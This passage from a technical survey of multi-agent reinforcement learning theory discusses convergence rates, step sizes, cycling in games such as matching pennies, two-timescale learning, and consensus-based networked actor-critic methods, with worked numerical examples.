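
Leonardos and colleagues prove that about 1/ε⁶ episodes suffice when the learners update after every episode. The step size is proportional to ε⁴. For the two robots and ε = 0.1, it is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, half a million times smaller than with exact gradients. The guarantee holds in expectation and for at least one of the policies produced during training, not necessarily the last one.

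*Gradient play in stochastic games* also reaches a bound of about 1/ε⁶ steps of experience, using the two-loop algorithm described earlier. The outer loop needs about 1/ε² updates, as with exact gradients, and each update needs about 1/ε⁴ steps. Estimating a value to accuracy ε takes about 1/ε² observations, and the proof adds another factor of 1/ε² because the agents try unattractive actions with a probability proportional to ε. With the theorem's constants, the two-robot example would require about 10³⁰ steps, even though it has only one state. The grid test described earlier used three million.

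Ding and colleagues reduced the exponent to 5. They assume that, for every joint policy, each agent's averaged Q-function is a weighted sum of known features of the state and the agent's own action. An agent has to estimate only the weights, so experience in one state helps it in others, and the number of states can be infinite. To get one observation, the agent lets the game run for a random time, notes the state and its action, and adds up its rewards over a second random period. The lengths of the two periods are distributed so that the expected value of this sum equals the averaged Q-function. The agent then fits the weights by linear regression. With a shared reward, the step size is the same as with exact values.

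A table of values, with one feature for each state and action, satisfies the assumption, so the improvement from 6 to 5 also applies to the earlier setting. With other features the assumption is strong, because the averaged Q-function changes with the other agents' policies and the features must fit every version of it.

Etesami (2026) reviews further work that reached comparable rates in *High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov α-Potential Games*. These rates are 1/ε⁵ samples for games that count the average reward per step, and an average gap that falls like T^(−1/5) over T rounds when agents observe only their own realised costs. Etesami also reports that *Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games* gives a quasi-polynomial bound for agents that see only part of the state. This bound grows faster than any fixed power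 of the problem size.

Etesami's own results cover games that only approximately have a potential, and they hold with high probability instead of in expectation. In the episodic version, all agents keep their policies fixed until they have visited every state a set number of times. Since they all see the state, they can tell without communicating when an episode ends. Each agent then updates its policy multiplicatively, keeping every action's probability above a minimum.

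The average Nash gap falls like T^(−1/4), where T is the number of episodes, so reaching accuracy ε takes about 1/ε⁴ episodes. While the step size still shrinks with T, each episode requires about √T visits to every state, which is about 1/ε² for that number of episodes. The total is again of order 1/ε⁶, so the guarantee is of a better kind but requires the same order of experience.

The bound also contains no mismatch factor, but an error term that doesn't vanish with more data takes its place. Let δ_P be the largest effect that one agent's action can have on the probabilities of the next state. Up to a constant, the extra error is

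L_d(1 + L_d)/(1 − γ), with L_d = γδ_P/(1 − γ).

For γ = 0.9 and δ_P = 0.01, this is about 1, a tenth of the largest possible gap. For δ_P = 0.1 it is about 17, more than the largest possible gap, so the bound is vacuous. The theorem is therefore useful mainly for large systems in which a single agent hardly influences the state, such as city traffic.

Etesami also analyses agents that learn continuously, each making one observation per time step and updating only the state it is in while the others keep learning. Earlier work on this setting had proved convergence only in the limit, using value estimates that adapt faster than the policies. In Etesami's analysis, the average gap falls like T^(−2/15), where T is the number of time steps, up to similar error terms. Halving the statistical part of the gap thus takes about 180 times as much experience, compared with 64 times at a rate of 1/ε⁶.

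### Step sizes in a simulated congestion game

Leonardos and colleagues tested independent learners on a game with eight agents, four locations (A to D) and two states. In the "safe" state, each agent's reward is its location's weight times the number of agents there, so agents prefer crowded locations. The weights increase from A to D. If more than four agents are in one location, the game moves to a "distancing" state, where the rewards are the same minus a large constant. It returns to the safe state only when no location has more than two agents.

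The agents used γ = 0.99 and estimated their gradients from batches of 20 episodes with 20 steps each. In one set of ten runs, all agents used a step size of 0.0001. In another, each agent drew its own step size between 0.00005 and 0.0005. The theoretical step size for this game is about 0.000000016, more than 6,000 times smaller than 0.0001.

In all runs, the agents learned to split evenly between C and D in the safe state, which earns the most without triggering the distancing state. In the distancing state, they learned to place two agents at each location. Runs with unequal step sizes converged faster because some agents took larger steps. With equal step sizes, the agents converged reliably at 0.0001 but not at 0.001, so the largest usable step size lay between those values.

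The learning curves show the distance between the current policies and the final policies of the same run. This distance falls to zero whenever learning settles, whether or not it settles at an equilibrium, so the evidence for an equilibrium is the agents' final arrangement. The agents also learned largely from near-term rewards because the episodes were short. With γ = 0.99, the first 20 steps carry only 18% of the total discounted weight.

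Sun and colleagues repeated the experiment with softmax learners. These converged faster than the learners with direct parameterisation, and the natural gradient was fastest. However, Sun and colleagues tuned the softmax methods' step sizes by grid search and took those of the direct methods from earlier papers, so part of the advantage may come from the tuning.

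## What happens when the agents' rewards differ?

The step-size rules for potential games work because each agent's gradient is its block of the gradient of a single function, the potential, so small steps increase that function. Agents with different rewards may have no such function. Each agent still follows the gradient of its own return, but the joint policy can cycle.

A test with second derivatives shows when this can happen. Suppose two agents with one probability each, p and q, both climb a function Φ, so that ∂V₁/∂p = ∂Φ/∂p and ∂V₂/∂q = ∂Φ/∂q. Differentiating the first equation by q and the second by p gives the same mixed derivative of Φ on both right-hand sides. Therefore

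∂²V₁/∂q∂p = ∂²V₂/∂p∂q.

A potential exists only if the second agent's policy affects the first agent's slope exactly as strongly as the first agent's policy affects the second's. In the corridor game both effects equal 3. In the prisoner's dilemma both equal −1, although the players' rewards differ. If the effects are unequal anywhere, the total gain along a path of policy changes depends on the route, which is how the players in the repeated prisoner's dilemma could return to their starting policies with gains adding up to 45.

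### Matching pennies

Two players each show heads or tails. If the coins match, player 1 wins 1 from player 2, and if they differ, player 2 wins 1 from player 1. Let p and q be the players' probabilities of showing heads, with p = 1/2 + u and q = 1/2 + v. Player 1's expected reward is 4uv and player 2's is −4uv. The slope of each player's reward in their own variable is 4v for player 1 and −4u for player 2. The mixed derivatives, 4 and −4, are unequal, so the game has no potential. The only Nash equilibrium is u = v = 0, where each player shows heads with probability 1/2.

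If each player stores only its own probability of heads, one simultaneous step of size η gives

u′ = u + 4ηv and v′ = v − 4ηu.

Squaring and adding, the cross terms cancel, which leaves

u′² + v′² = (1 + 16η²)(u² + v²).

The factor exceeds 1 for every step size, so the players spiral away from the equilibrium. With η = 0.1 and a starting distance of 0.1, the distance reaches 0.5 after about 22 updates, and the policies soon hit the edge of the square. They then keep circling near the edge, and at every update at least one player could gain about 0.7 or more by changing its policy. With η = 0.01, the distance takes about 2,000 updates to grow from 0.1 to 0.5. Smaller steps only slow the spiral, and in the limit of very small steps the players follow a circle forever.

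Taking turns let the robots in the last section use steps of any size, but it doesn't bring the players to the equilibrium either. If player 2 responds to player 1's new policy and η is below 1/2, the policies stop drifting outward but move around an ellipse.

In one-state zero-sum games, averaging the policies over the whole run recovers the equilibrium. The proof of this requires each player's return to be linear, or at least concave, in its own policy. Markov games with several states lack this property, so averaging may fail there.

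### Equilibria that learners almost surely miss

Matching pennies at least leaves the players circling the equilibrium. In other games the gradients push them away from it even with arbitrarily small steps. Mazumdar, Ratliff and colleagues (2020), in *Policy-Gradient Algorithms Have No Guarantees of Convergence in Linear Quadratic Games*, show this for a standard model from control theory. The state z is a list of numbers, such as a vehicle's position and speed, and it changes according to

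z(t+1) = A z(t) + B₁u₁(t) + … + Bₙuₙ(t),

where uᵢ is player i's control input and the matrices A and Bᵢ describe the system. Each player pays a cost at every step that is quadratic in the state and in its own input, and the players weigh the parts of the state differently. Player i's policy is a matrix Kᵢ with uᵢ = −Kᵢz, and each player lowers its own total cost by gradient descent on Kᵢ.

Every stationary point of this process is a Nash equilibrium if the players keep the system stable and the random starting states vary in every direction. With the other players' policies fixed, a player faces a single-agent control problem, and earlier work showed that a zero gradient in that problem implies an optimal policy. The reasoning is the same as for gradient domination in games with finitely many states. If the game has only one equilibrium, the learners cannot converge to any other point.

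Whether the learners can settle at the equilibrium depends on how their gradients change around it. Take two players with one parameter each. Let a and b be the second derivatives of the players' costs with respect to their own parameters, and let c and d be the mixed second derivatives of the first and second player's costs. A small deviation from the equilibrium evolves according to the matrix with rows (a, c) and (d, b). At an equilibrium, a and b can't be negative, because a player could then lower its cost by changing only its own parameter. But if cd is greater than ab, the matrix has a negative eigenvalue, and the updates enlarge deviations along its eigenvector.

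In a zero-sum game d = −c, so cd is never positive and this can't happen. Mazumdar and colleagues point out that the zero-sum structure also rules it out in linear-quadratic games.

Their theorem covers any number of players and parameters. It assumes that at least one eigenvalue of the matrix has a negative real part, that the rest have positive real parts, and that each step size is below 1/L, where L bounds how fast the combined gradient changes near the equilibrium. Under these assumptions, the set of nearby starting policies from which learning converges to the equilibrium has zero volume, so players who start at random near it almost surely do not converge to it. The proof adapts the saddle-avoidance argument for a single objective.

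Mazumdar and colleagues tested how often the condition holds in two-player games with a two-dimensional state, one input per player and random entries between 0 and 1 in A. For each choice of the other parameters, they sampled 1,000 games, computed an equilibrium and checked the eigenvalues numerically. Between 0% and 25% of the games met the condition, depending on the parameters. These percentages apply to this family of games, with cost weights the researchers chose, and aren't estimates for practical control problems.

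They then simulated learning in two of these games, starting both players within 0.25 of the equilibrium and using a step size of 0.05. In the first game the eigenvalues at the equilibrium were 10.88, 2.02, −0.21 and −0.06, so a deviation in the most unstable direction doubles about every 66 updates. In both games the players moved away from the equilibrium and ended in a cycle, and different starts led to the same cycle. The time averages of the policies also missed the equilibrium. Learning also cycled in a three-player game.

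Other update rules and extra noise may avoid the problem. Etesami cites later work by Hambly and others, who proved that natural policy gradient converges to a Nash equilibrium in games of this type with a finite horizon and additional random disturbances.

### One slow player and one fast player

*Independent Policy Gradient Methods for Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich, 2020) gives a guarantee for independent policy gradient in two-player zero-sum Markov games. To their knowledge, this was the first such result to hold after a finite number of episodes. Each player sees the state, its own actions and the rewards, and uses REINFORCE. The game stops with at least some fixed probability at every step. The players update simultaneously, but one takes much smaller steps than the other (a *two-timescale rule*).

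Matching pennies shows why this helps. Suppose player 1 uses a step size of 0.001 and player 2 uses 0.1. If player 1 shows heads too often, player 2 moves to "always tails" before player 1's policy has changed much. Player 1's gradient then points back towards the fair coin. When player 1 slightly overshoots, player 2 switches to "always heads", which pushes player 1 back again. Player 1's probability of heads ends up swinging within about 0.05 of 1/2, so a perfect opponent could win only about 0.1 per round from it. Player 2's probability swings over the whole range from 0 to 1. The width of player 1's range shrinks with the square root of the ratio of player 2's step size to player 1's, so making it ten times narrower requires a ratio of 10,000 instead of 100.

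The proof for Markov games works the same way. Suppose the slow player x tries to minimize the value V(x, y) and the fast player y tries to maximize it.

1. Define the slow player's worst case as W(x), the largest V(x, y) over all policies y. In matching pennies this is 2|u|. If the fast player always used a best reply, the slow player's gradient steps would descend W.
2. Gradient domination holds for each player separately, so the fast player's remaining loss is small whenever its gradient is small. Because x barely moves between updates, the fast player has time to catch up. Daskalakis and colleagues prove that on average it stays close to a best reply in value.
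3. W can have kinks, like 2|u| at zero, so the proof works with a smoothed version of it. A small gradient of the smoothed function, together with gradient domination for the slow player, implies that W is near its minimum.

To reach accuracy ε, the slow player uses a step size proportional to ε^10.5 and the fast player uses one proportional to ε⁶. If the constants of proportionality are equal, the fast player's step size is about 32,000 times larger for ε = 0.1. Both players also explore by choosing a random action, with probability proportional to ε for the slow player and ε² for the fast one. The number of episodes needed is polynomial in 1/ε, the numbers of states and actions, the inverse of the stopping probability, and a mismatch factor. This factor is milder than the one for potential games because it considers only pairs of policies in which one player responds optimally to the other.

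The theorem covers only the slow player, whose worst case W, averaged over the episodes, is within ε of the best achievable. A policy picked at random from the slow player's training history is therefore good in expectation, but its final policy may not be. The fast player gets no guarantee, which matches its swings in matching pennies. To get a good policy for the fast player too, the players can run the method again with the roles reversed, which doubles the training. The players also have to agree beforehand who will be slow, a small amount of coordination that the independent learners in potential games did not need.

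Daskalakis and colleagues call the two-timescale rule necessary because plain gradient steps with equal sizes can cycle, as in matching pennies. They also cite a 1990 result by Anne Condon for games in which only one player acts in each state. Learning in these games can cycle if both players jump to their best replies, but it converges if one improves its policy gradually while the other plays a best reply. None of this rules out other update rules with equal step sizes.

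One such rule is the *extragradient* method. Both players take a trial step, compute their gradients at the trial policies, and then apply those gradients to their original policies. In matching pennies, this multiplies the squared distance from the equilibrium by 1 − 16η² + 256η⁴. For η = 0.1 the factor is 0.87, so the players converge, whereas plain steps give a factor of 1.16.

For Markov games, Daskalakis and colleagues had only experimental evidence for the method. They tested it on a single-state game in which the players' actions determine both the reward and the probability that the game stops. They showed that this game violates a condition of the usual convergence proof, which requires that the players' combined gradients never point away from the equilibrium. The method still converged in both plotted examples, though slowly and with oscillations in one. In 2020 they listed a convergence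 proof as an open problem.

### Starting next to a strict equilibrium

Games without a potential can still have strict equilibria, and gradient learners that start close enough to one reach it in finitely many updates, as described earlier. At a strict equilibrium, each agent's equilibrium action has a higher slope than its other actions. Let Δ be the smallest gap between the slope of an equilibrium action and that of any alternative, over all agents and states, with the factor d(s)/(1 − γ) from the gradient formula included. Near the equilibrium, the slopes change too little to close the gap Δ, so every agent keeps moving towards its equilibrium action.

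*Gradient play in stochastic games* measures the distance D from the equilibrium by adding up the absolute changes in an agent's action probabilities in one state and taking the largest such sum over agents and states. The theorem applies if the starting distance is at most

Δ(1 − γ)³ / (8n|S| Σ|Aᵢ|).

Each update then reduces D by at least ηΔ/2 until it reaches zero, so the agents arrive after at most 2D/(ηΔ) updates, rounded up.

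The result also applies to games without a potential, such as matching pennies with a third action, "stay out". If both players stay out, each gets 1/2. If only one does, both get 0. If both show coins, the winner gets 1 and the loser 0. Staying out together is a strict equilibrium, because a player who deviates alone earns 0 instead of 1/2. With γ = 0.9, Δ is 5 and the radius is about 0.00005, so each player may initially show a coin with a probability of at most 0.00003. With any step size above about 0.00002, learners that start inside this radius reach the equilibrium in one update.

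The true region is much larger. If both players stay out with probability above 2/3, staying out has the highest slope for both, and its probability rises at every update until it reaches 1. Players who initially play only heads and tails never begin to stay out, so they circle as before and learning does not converge.

The theorem doesn't contradict the linear-quadratic results, because in linear-quadratic games, as in the earlier game with real-number choices, joint effects can outweigh the loss from a small deviation. The theorem doesn't cover matching pennies, because that game's only equilibrium is mixed.

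### Games that almost have a potential

In many games, the agents' rewards are neither identical nor completely opposed. In a Markov α-potential game, changes in the best-fitting candidate potential Φ, or *near-potential function*, match the agents' individual gains to within the mismatch α described earlier.

The joint policy with the highest Φ is an α-Nash equilibrium, because no agent can gain more than α by changing only its own policy. If agents take turns and switch policies only when they gain more than some ε > α, each switch raises Φ by at least ε − α, so they stop after at most (Φ_max − Φ_min)/(ε − α) switches, at an ε-Nash equilibrium. Switches that gain less than α may lower Φ, so agents that make them may cycle.

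In the corridor game, conflict between the robots adds to α. Suppose robot 1 receives an extra c when the robots choose the same corridor and loses c when they don't, while robot 2 receives the opposite. This adds c times matching pennies to the shared reward. If the robots take turns switching corridors until they have cycled through all four joint actions, the changes in shared reward cancel, but in one direction every switch brings an extra 2c to the robot that makes it. No function can match the switching robot's change in reward on all four switches with an error below 2c. The original shared reward has an error of exactly 2c on each, so α = 2c.

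The learners' behaviour changes less smoothly than α. For c below 1/2, meeting in either corridor remains a strict equilibrium. Between 1/2 and 1, robot 2 earns more by leaving corridor b than by meeting there, and the gradient of its expected reward towards choosing a is positive at every joint policy. Both robots then end in corridor a from any start, so some conflict between the rewards removes the poor equilibrium. Above 1, robot 2 also earns more by leaving corridor a than by meeting there. No pure equilibrium is left, and learners near the remaining mixed equilibrium spiral away from it, as in matching pennies.

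For learning from experience, Etesami's September 2026 analysis bounds the *Nash regret*, which is the Nash gap averaged over training. The T^(−1/4) rate described earlier is the speed at which this average approaches a floor. Besides the term for the agents' influence on the next state, the floor contains a term for α, up to a constant factor:

√n · A_max^(1/3) · (1 + L_d)^(2/3) · α^(1/6) / (1 − γ).

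For two agents with two actions each and no influence on the state, with γ = 0.9, this term is about 18α^(1/6). The largest possible gap is 10, and the term falls below that only when α is below about 0.03. It falls to 1 only when α is about 3 × 10⁻⁸. Halving the term requires dividing α by 64.

The constant in front of T^(−1/4) also grows as α shrinks, roughly like α^(−1/12) if the agents' estimates are unbiased. In a game with an exact potential, the best rate this theorem gives is T^(−1/6), with α set to about 1/T.

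The bound is much tighter when Φ is itself the discounted sum of a one-step function of the state and the joint action. Etesami shows that α then enters only as an additive term, so an α of 0.1 adds about 0.1 to the guaranteed gap. For the same α, the general formula gives 12, which is more than the largest possible gap.

Etesami applies this to congestion games in which each resource has its own changing state. For example, job owners choose among machines whose processing speeds vary, and they observe only their own delays. If the number of users has little effect on how each machine's state changes, the game is close to a potential game and the floor is low.

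### Any rewards, but separate dynamics

Another approach restricts the dynamics instead of the rewards. *Fully Online Decentralized Learning in Stochastic Games with Unknown Independent Chains* (Etesami, October 2026) studies games in which each player has its own state, which only its own actions affect. For example, households with solar panels and batteries each control their own stored energy, but the electricity price depends on everyone's demand. Each household observes its own battery level, consumption and reward, and doesn't know in advance how its battery level will evolve.

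The analysis replaces each player's policy with its *occupancy measure*, the share of time the player spends in each of its states taking each action. Because the players' states evolve independently, the long-run probability of a joint state and action is the product of the players' shares. A player's average reward is therefore linear in its own occupancy measure when the others' are fixed, as in a one-state game.

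After every step, each player uses the one reward it received to estimate the gradient with respect to its own occupancy measure, then adjusts that measure slightly in the gradient's direction. It also counts its own state changes to estimate its transition probabilities. It updates the set of plausible probabilities only when the count for some state and action reaches 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. The players don't need to coordinate these updates.

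For arbitrary rewards, each player's average *regret* falls like T^(−1/2), up to logarithmic factors. Regret here is how much more a player would have earned with the best single fixed policy, against the policies the others actually used. This standard is weaker than Nash regret, which compares the player with a new best reply at every update. For example, two matching-pennies players who circle the equilibrium at a distance of 0.3 have zero regret over each full lap, because each player's rewards and its opponent's bias both average to zero. Yet at every moment one of them could gain at least 0.3 by changing its policy.

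When all players have low regret, their history of play is close to a *coarse correlated equilibrium*. If a joint policy is drawn at random from this history, no player can expect to gain much by committing in advance to a fixed policy instead. Finding a stationary Nash equilibrium in these games is much harder. It is PPAD-hard even when the transition probabilities are known, so experts don't expect an efficient general algorithm for it.

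The constants depend on each player's own states and not on their combinations, whose number grows exponentially with the number of players. They are still large. The theorem applies only after

T ≥ 256 S³AH⁴/δ⁴

steps, where S and A are the largest numbers of states and actions of any player, H is the longest expected time a player needs to visit all its states, and δ is the minimum share of time for each state and action. For two states, two actions, H = 4 and δ = 0.05, this is about 170 billion steps.

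With step sizes that shrink over time, the same algorithm converges to an approximate Nash equilibrium if the game is *variationally stable*, meaning that it has a unique equilibrium and the players' combined gradient points towards it from every other point. The prisoner's dilemma meets this condition because each player's gradient always points towards defecting. The corridor game doesn't, because it has several equilibria. Matching pennies narrowly fails because its gradient (4v, −4u) is always at a right angle to the direction of the equilibrium. The result guarantees convergence only in the limit and gives no rate.

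## What must agents observe or tell each other?

The households with batteries knew only their own stored energy, consumption and reward. Most of the earlier guarantees require learners to know more, although the literature also calls those learners independent.

### What independent learners still have in common

In most of those results, every agent observes the whole state. Each warehouse robot would know where the other robot and every parcel are, which in practice requires shared sensors or a radio link. Etesami's agents also use the shared state to end their episodes at the same time.

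Agents that estimate gradients from samples must also keep their policies fixed over the same period. If one agent has a shorter sampling phase and updates while another is still collecting data, the second agent's estimates mix data from its partner's old and new policies.

The agents also need matching settings. The step sizes used in the proofs depend on the number of agents and the largest number of actions, and in zero-sum games the players must agree on who learns slowly. In *Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games* (May 2026), the players exchange no messages and never see each other's actions, observations, rewards or policies. They do agree beforehand to run the same algorithm with the same number of episodes per update, step sizes, memory length and exploration probability. A designer can supply all of this once, before learning starts.

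### Partial observation without messages

The same paper drops the shared state. Each agent has a local state that only its own actions affect, and it receives a noisy observation of that state. Rewards depend on all agents' states and actions and have a potential at each of the game's H steps.

An agent that can't see its state may need its whole history to act well. The algorithm keeps only the last m observations and the actions between them, and treats this window as if it were the state. That works if old information fades, a condition with the name *filter stability*. Take two different beliefs about the current state, and let the same action and the same new observation follow both. The distance between the beliefs must then shrink by at least a factor of 1 − ρ. Under this condition, forgetting everything older than the window changes an agent's return by at most

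4H²(1 − ρ)^(m−1).

For H = 20 and ρ = 0.5, a window of m = 15 brings this error below 0.1, while the largest possible return is 20. With two observations and two actions, there are then 2²⁹ possible windows, about 537 million. The bound is quasi-polynomial because the window length must grow logarithmically with the desired accuracy, and the number of windows grows exponentially with that length.

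Each update has four steps:

1. All agents play T episodes with fixed policies, and choose a random action with probability ζ.
2. Each agent counts which windows follow which and averages its rewards. This gives it a model of the single-agent problem it faces while the others hold still.
3. It computes the value of every action in every window, working backwards from the last step.
4. In each window it moves a share η of its probability to the best action.

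With η = 1 the agents could swap corridors forever, as in the earlier example of best replies. The theorem instead uses a share η proportional to 1/√(N²H³k) at update k, for N agents. After a number of updates proportional to N⁴/ε², at least one of the joint policies is an ε-Nash equilibrium with high probability. This number doesn't grow exponentially with N.

T is still enormous because it contains the factor (A/(βε))^(2m), where A is the number of actions and β is a lower bound on the probability of every observation in every state. With ε = β = 0.1, two agents and the numbers above, T exceeds 10⁸⁰. A perfect sensor violates the condition on β, so the paper suggests that players could add noise to their own observations. The learners must also visit the windows that a best reply would visit. The algorithm converged in simulations of a shared radio channel and of cooperative navigation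 on a grid.

### Private rewards and a shared average

Suppose the agents see the state but keep their rewards private, while still aiming to maximise the average reward. In the corridor game, let robot 1 earn 4 for (a,a) and robot 2 earn 2 for (b,b), with no other rewards, so that their average equals the earlier common reward. If each robot takes small gradient steps on its own expected reward from p = q = 1/2, p rises and q falls until robot 1 always chooses a and robot 2 chooses a about 35% of the time. Robot 2 then has zero gradient, because it earns nothing whichever action it chooses, and the average reward stays at 0.71. If both robots had followed the gradient of the average reward, they would have reached (a,a), where the average is 2.

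The agents therefore need to compute the average without a central node that collects the rewards. They can do this by repeating a *consensus step*, in which each agent replaces its number with a weighted average of its own number and those of its neighbours in a communication network. Take three agents in a line, where only the middle one can talk to both others. Each end agent gives weight 2/3 to its own number and 1/3 to the middle agent's, while the middle agent gives 1/3 to each of the three numbers. If they start with 6, 0 and 0, they hold 4, 2 and 0 after one round and about 3.3, 2 and 0.7 after two. The largest error shrinks by a third in each round after the first, so all three numbers converge to the true average of 2.

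These weights are *doubly stochastic*: the weights on what each agent receives sum to 1, and so do the weights on what it sends out. If every agent averaged its neighbourhood with equal weights, the end agents would use 1/2 and 1/2. The three numbers would still converge, but to 1.71, because the middle agent's number would count for more than either of the others. The network must also be connected, since otherwise each separate part finds only its own average.

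### A networked actor-critic

Kaiqing Zhang and others combined consensus with policy gradients in 2018. According to Luo and Li (2022), in *Finite-Time Analysis of Decentralized Single-Timescale Actor-Critic*, theirs was the first fully decentralised actor-critic with a convergence proof. Every agent has an actor, which holds its own policy, and a critic, which estimates the value V(s) of the average reward under the joint policy. The critic is linear: it multiplies known features φ(s) of the state by weights w. One round goes as follows:

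1. All agents observe the state s, act, receive their private rewards and observe the next state s′.
2. Each agent replaces its critic weights by a weighted average of its own and its neighbours' weights.
3. Each agent computes the *temporal-difference error*, its own reward plus γV(s′) minus V(s), and moves its weights in the direction that reduces this error.
4. Each agent improves a model of the average reward in the same way, by averaging with neighbours and then correcting towards its private reward.
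5. Each actor takes a gradient step. It multiplies the gradient of the log-probability of its own action by the temporal-difference error, with the modelled average reward in place of its own.

Consensus on weights works because the critic is linear. Double stochasticity keeps the mean of all weights unchanged in step 2, and averaging step 3 over the agents gives the update

w̄ ← w̄ + β( r̄ + γφ(s′)·w̄ − φ(s)·w̄ ) φ(s),

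where β is the critic's step size and r̄ the average reward. The mean critic thus learns from the average reward, although no agent ever sees it. The price is that the model in step 4 requires each agent to observe everybody's actions.

In *Sample and Communication-Efficient Decentralized Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2022), agents keep their actions private. They send each other noisy rewards, run several rounds of averaging on them, and reduce the noise further by averaging over a batch of samples. However, the noise multiplies the reward, so a reward of zero is sent as exactly zero. Luo and Li also have a variant with noisy rewards, but its agents must communicate at every step.

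### How fast the actor may move

The critic estimates the value of a policy that keeps changing. In the 2018 algorithm, the actor's step sizes shrink faster than the critic's, so in the limit the critic's estimate matches the current policy's value. This separation of time scales gives convergence but no convergence rate. Chen and colleagues instead run the critic almost to convergence before each actor step. Luo and Li use step sizes of the same order for both. Their proof relies on a smoothness property, that a small change in the policy changes the ideal critic weights by a small and predictable amount, which limits how far the critic lags behind the policy.

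In the table, ε is the target for the average squared length of the gradient, and the orders leave out constants.

| Algorithm | What neighbours exchange | Pace of actor and critic | Samples | Communication rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaiqing Zhang and others, 2018 | critic and reward-model weights | actor's steps shrink faster | no rate | one per step |
| Chen and colleagues | critic weights, noisy rewards | critic nearly converges first | ε⁻² ln(1/ε) | ε⁻¹ ln(1/ε) |
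| Luo and Li | critic and reward-model weights | same order | ε⁻² up to logarithms | about ε^(−3/2) at best |

Luo and Li's agents need to communicate only once every ε^(−1/2) steps. For ε = 0.01, that is roughly 1,000 rounds of communication, compared with 460 for Chen and colleagues' agents and 10,000 if agents communicated at every step.

### Sharing weights or sharing rewards

The amount of communication depends on the size of each message as well as the number of rounds, and a critic may have thousands of weights. *Consensus-based Decentralized Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Random Access Network Optimization* (Oh, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method in which agents average only their latest rewards, one number each, and every agent then trains its own critic on the result. The paper estimates that this takes on the order of 1/ε² numbers, compared with d log(1/ε) for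 sharing d critic weights. Ignoring constant factors, for d = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, sharing rewards takes 100 numbers and sharing weights takes 2,300. At ε = 0.01, sharing rewards takes more, 10,000 numbers compared with 4,600.

The experiment used four wireless devices that share a channel and must avoid transmitting at the same time. Over 20 runs, the devices reached a throughput of 57.7 megabits per second, against 58.1 for training with a central critic and 50.0 for the best method without learning. The theory is weaker than this result. The abstract refers to global convergence, but the theorem bounds only the squared gradient, and the bound contains the constant 72N(r_max + (1 + γ)R_w)², where N is the number of devices, r_max is the largest reward and R_w is another constant. For four devices and r_max = 1, this term is at least 288, however long the devices train.

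### Seeing only the neighbourhood

Most of these critics see the global state, but the wireless devices' critics see all of it except the packet queue lengths. Seeing this much is unrealistic with many agents, and Zhang and colleagues, whose corridor game is the example here, study agents that see only part of the network. Each agent's policy depends only on its own local state. Its next local state depends on its action and on the current states of itself and its direct neighbours. Rewards are also local, and the agents maximise the average per-step sum of these rewards.

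Distant agents influence an agent only through a chain of neighbours, and the influence weakens if every link transmits it imperfectly. The *exponential decay* condition makes this precise. Let Qᵢ be the Q-function for agent i's own reward. Changing the states and actions of all agents more than k links away may change Qᵢ by at most

cρ^(k+1), with ρ < 1.

A sufficient condition is that the influences on any agent's next state add up to at most ρ, in which case c is the largest reward divided by 1 − ρ. For rewards up to 1 and ρ = 0.5, the bound is 0.5 for k = 1 and 0.125 for k = 3. The sum includes the agent's influence on itself, so a robot that fully controls its own position already violates the condition.

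Under exponential decay, a *k-hop critic*, which uses information only from agents within k links, has an error of order ρ^(k+1). Agent i's action also affects other agents' rewards, so its actor adds up the critic values of all agents within k links, leaving out the rest. This requires one number from each of those agents at each step.

A larger k reduces the error but makes the critic's table grow very quickly. Zhang and colleagues therefore compress the table into d features per agent, which adds an approximation error ε_FA. If d stays fixed while k grows, the same number of features must describe a larger neighbourhood, so ε_FA may rise.

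Their theorem for this actor-critic lets the critic's step size shrink like t^(−b) and the actor's like t^(−a), with

1/2 < b < 1 and (1 + b)/2 < a < 1.

The smallest expected squared gradient during training is then of order

T^(−(1−a)) + ε_FA² + ρ^(2(k+1)).

The exponent a must exceed 3/4, so the first term falls more slowly than T^(−1/4), and halving it takes more than 16 times as many steps. With b = 0.6 and a = 0.85, it takes about 100 times as many. The actor must be this slow because each policy change moves the critic's target, which adds a term α²/β² to the bound, where α and β are the actor and critic step sizes. If T is known in advance and the step sizes are fixed, the terms balance when α is of order T^(−3/5) and β of order T^(−2/5). The bound then falls like T^(−2/5), up to logarithmic factors.

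The proof also assumes that the critic learns at some minimum speed under every policy. But as a softmax policy approaches a deterministic one, the agent almost never tries some actions, so its critic learns their values ever more slowly. The assumption can therefore hold only if the softmax scores stay bounded. The theorem guarantees a stationary point, which need not be a Nash equilibrium when observations are local, as in the hidden marker example. Zhang and colleagues get a stronger result by adding a large entropy bonus.

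The experiment shows the trade-off between k and d. Machines are arranged on a path or a square grid, and each is either healthy or unhealthy. Each agent decides whether to intervene, which carries a penalty. A machine's health depends on its neighbours' health and previous actions. Each setting had 12 runs of 3,000 steps, with 8 to 64 machines.

| Critic | Path | Grid |
|---|---|---|
| k = 1, d = 16 | 0.676 | – |
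| k = 2, d = 16 | – | about 0.058 |
| k = 3, d = 16 | 0.392 | about 0.058 |
| k from 1 to 3, d = 64 | about 0.676 | about 0.676 |
| full table, best k | 0.369 | about 0.058 |

The entries are rewards per agent. Agents that observed a larger neighbourhood earned less when the critic had only 16 features. The margin of ±0.148 on the value 0.392 suggests that some runs learned well and others hardly at all. The tabular critic's failure is unsurprising, because each machine has four local states and two actions, so a neighbourhood of seven machines on a path has about two million combinations, and the 25 machines within three links on a grid have about 4 × 10²². Larger neighbourhoods at best matched k = 1, so the experiment gives no reason for agents to observe machines beyond their direct neighbours.

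### Two claims of global convergence

Two papers from 2025 make the stronger claim that networked agents with neural networks approach the best joint policy. Chen and colleagues had already stated a bound of this kind for linear critics. Such claims cannot hold without further conditions. In the corridor game, agents with separate policies who follow the gradient of the average reward end in corridor b if they start with p and q below 1/3, however well they communicate. Any such result must therefore either exclude this game by assumption or include an error term that stays large in it.

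Zhang, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Finite-Time Global Optimality Convergence in Deep Neural Actor-Critic Methods*, let every agent see the global state and all actions. Each agent trains a neural critic on its private rewards and then averages the network's weights with its neighbours. It also averages temporal-difference errors with them before each actor step. Because the networks are nonlinear, averaging after training differs from training on the average reward, and much of the proof bounds this difference. The theorem assumes that:

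- the communication weights are doubly stochastic, and every positive weight is at least η;
- the states and actions form an irreducible, aperiodic chain that settles into a stationary distribution, and rewards are bounded;
- the objective and the critic change at a bounded rate with their parameters;
- a critic network can match the Q-function of every policy to within ε_critic;
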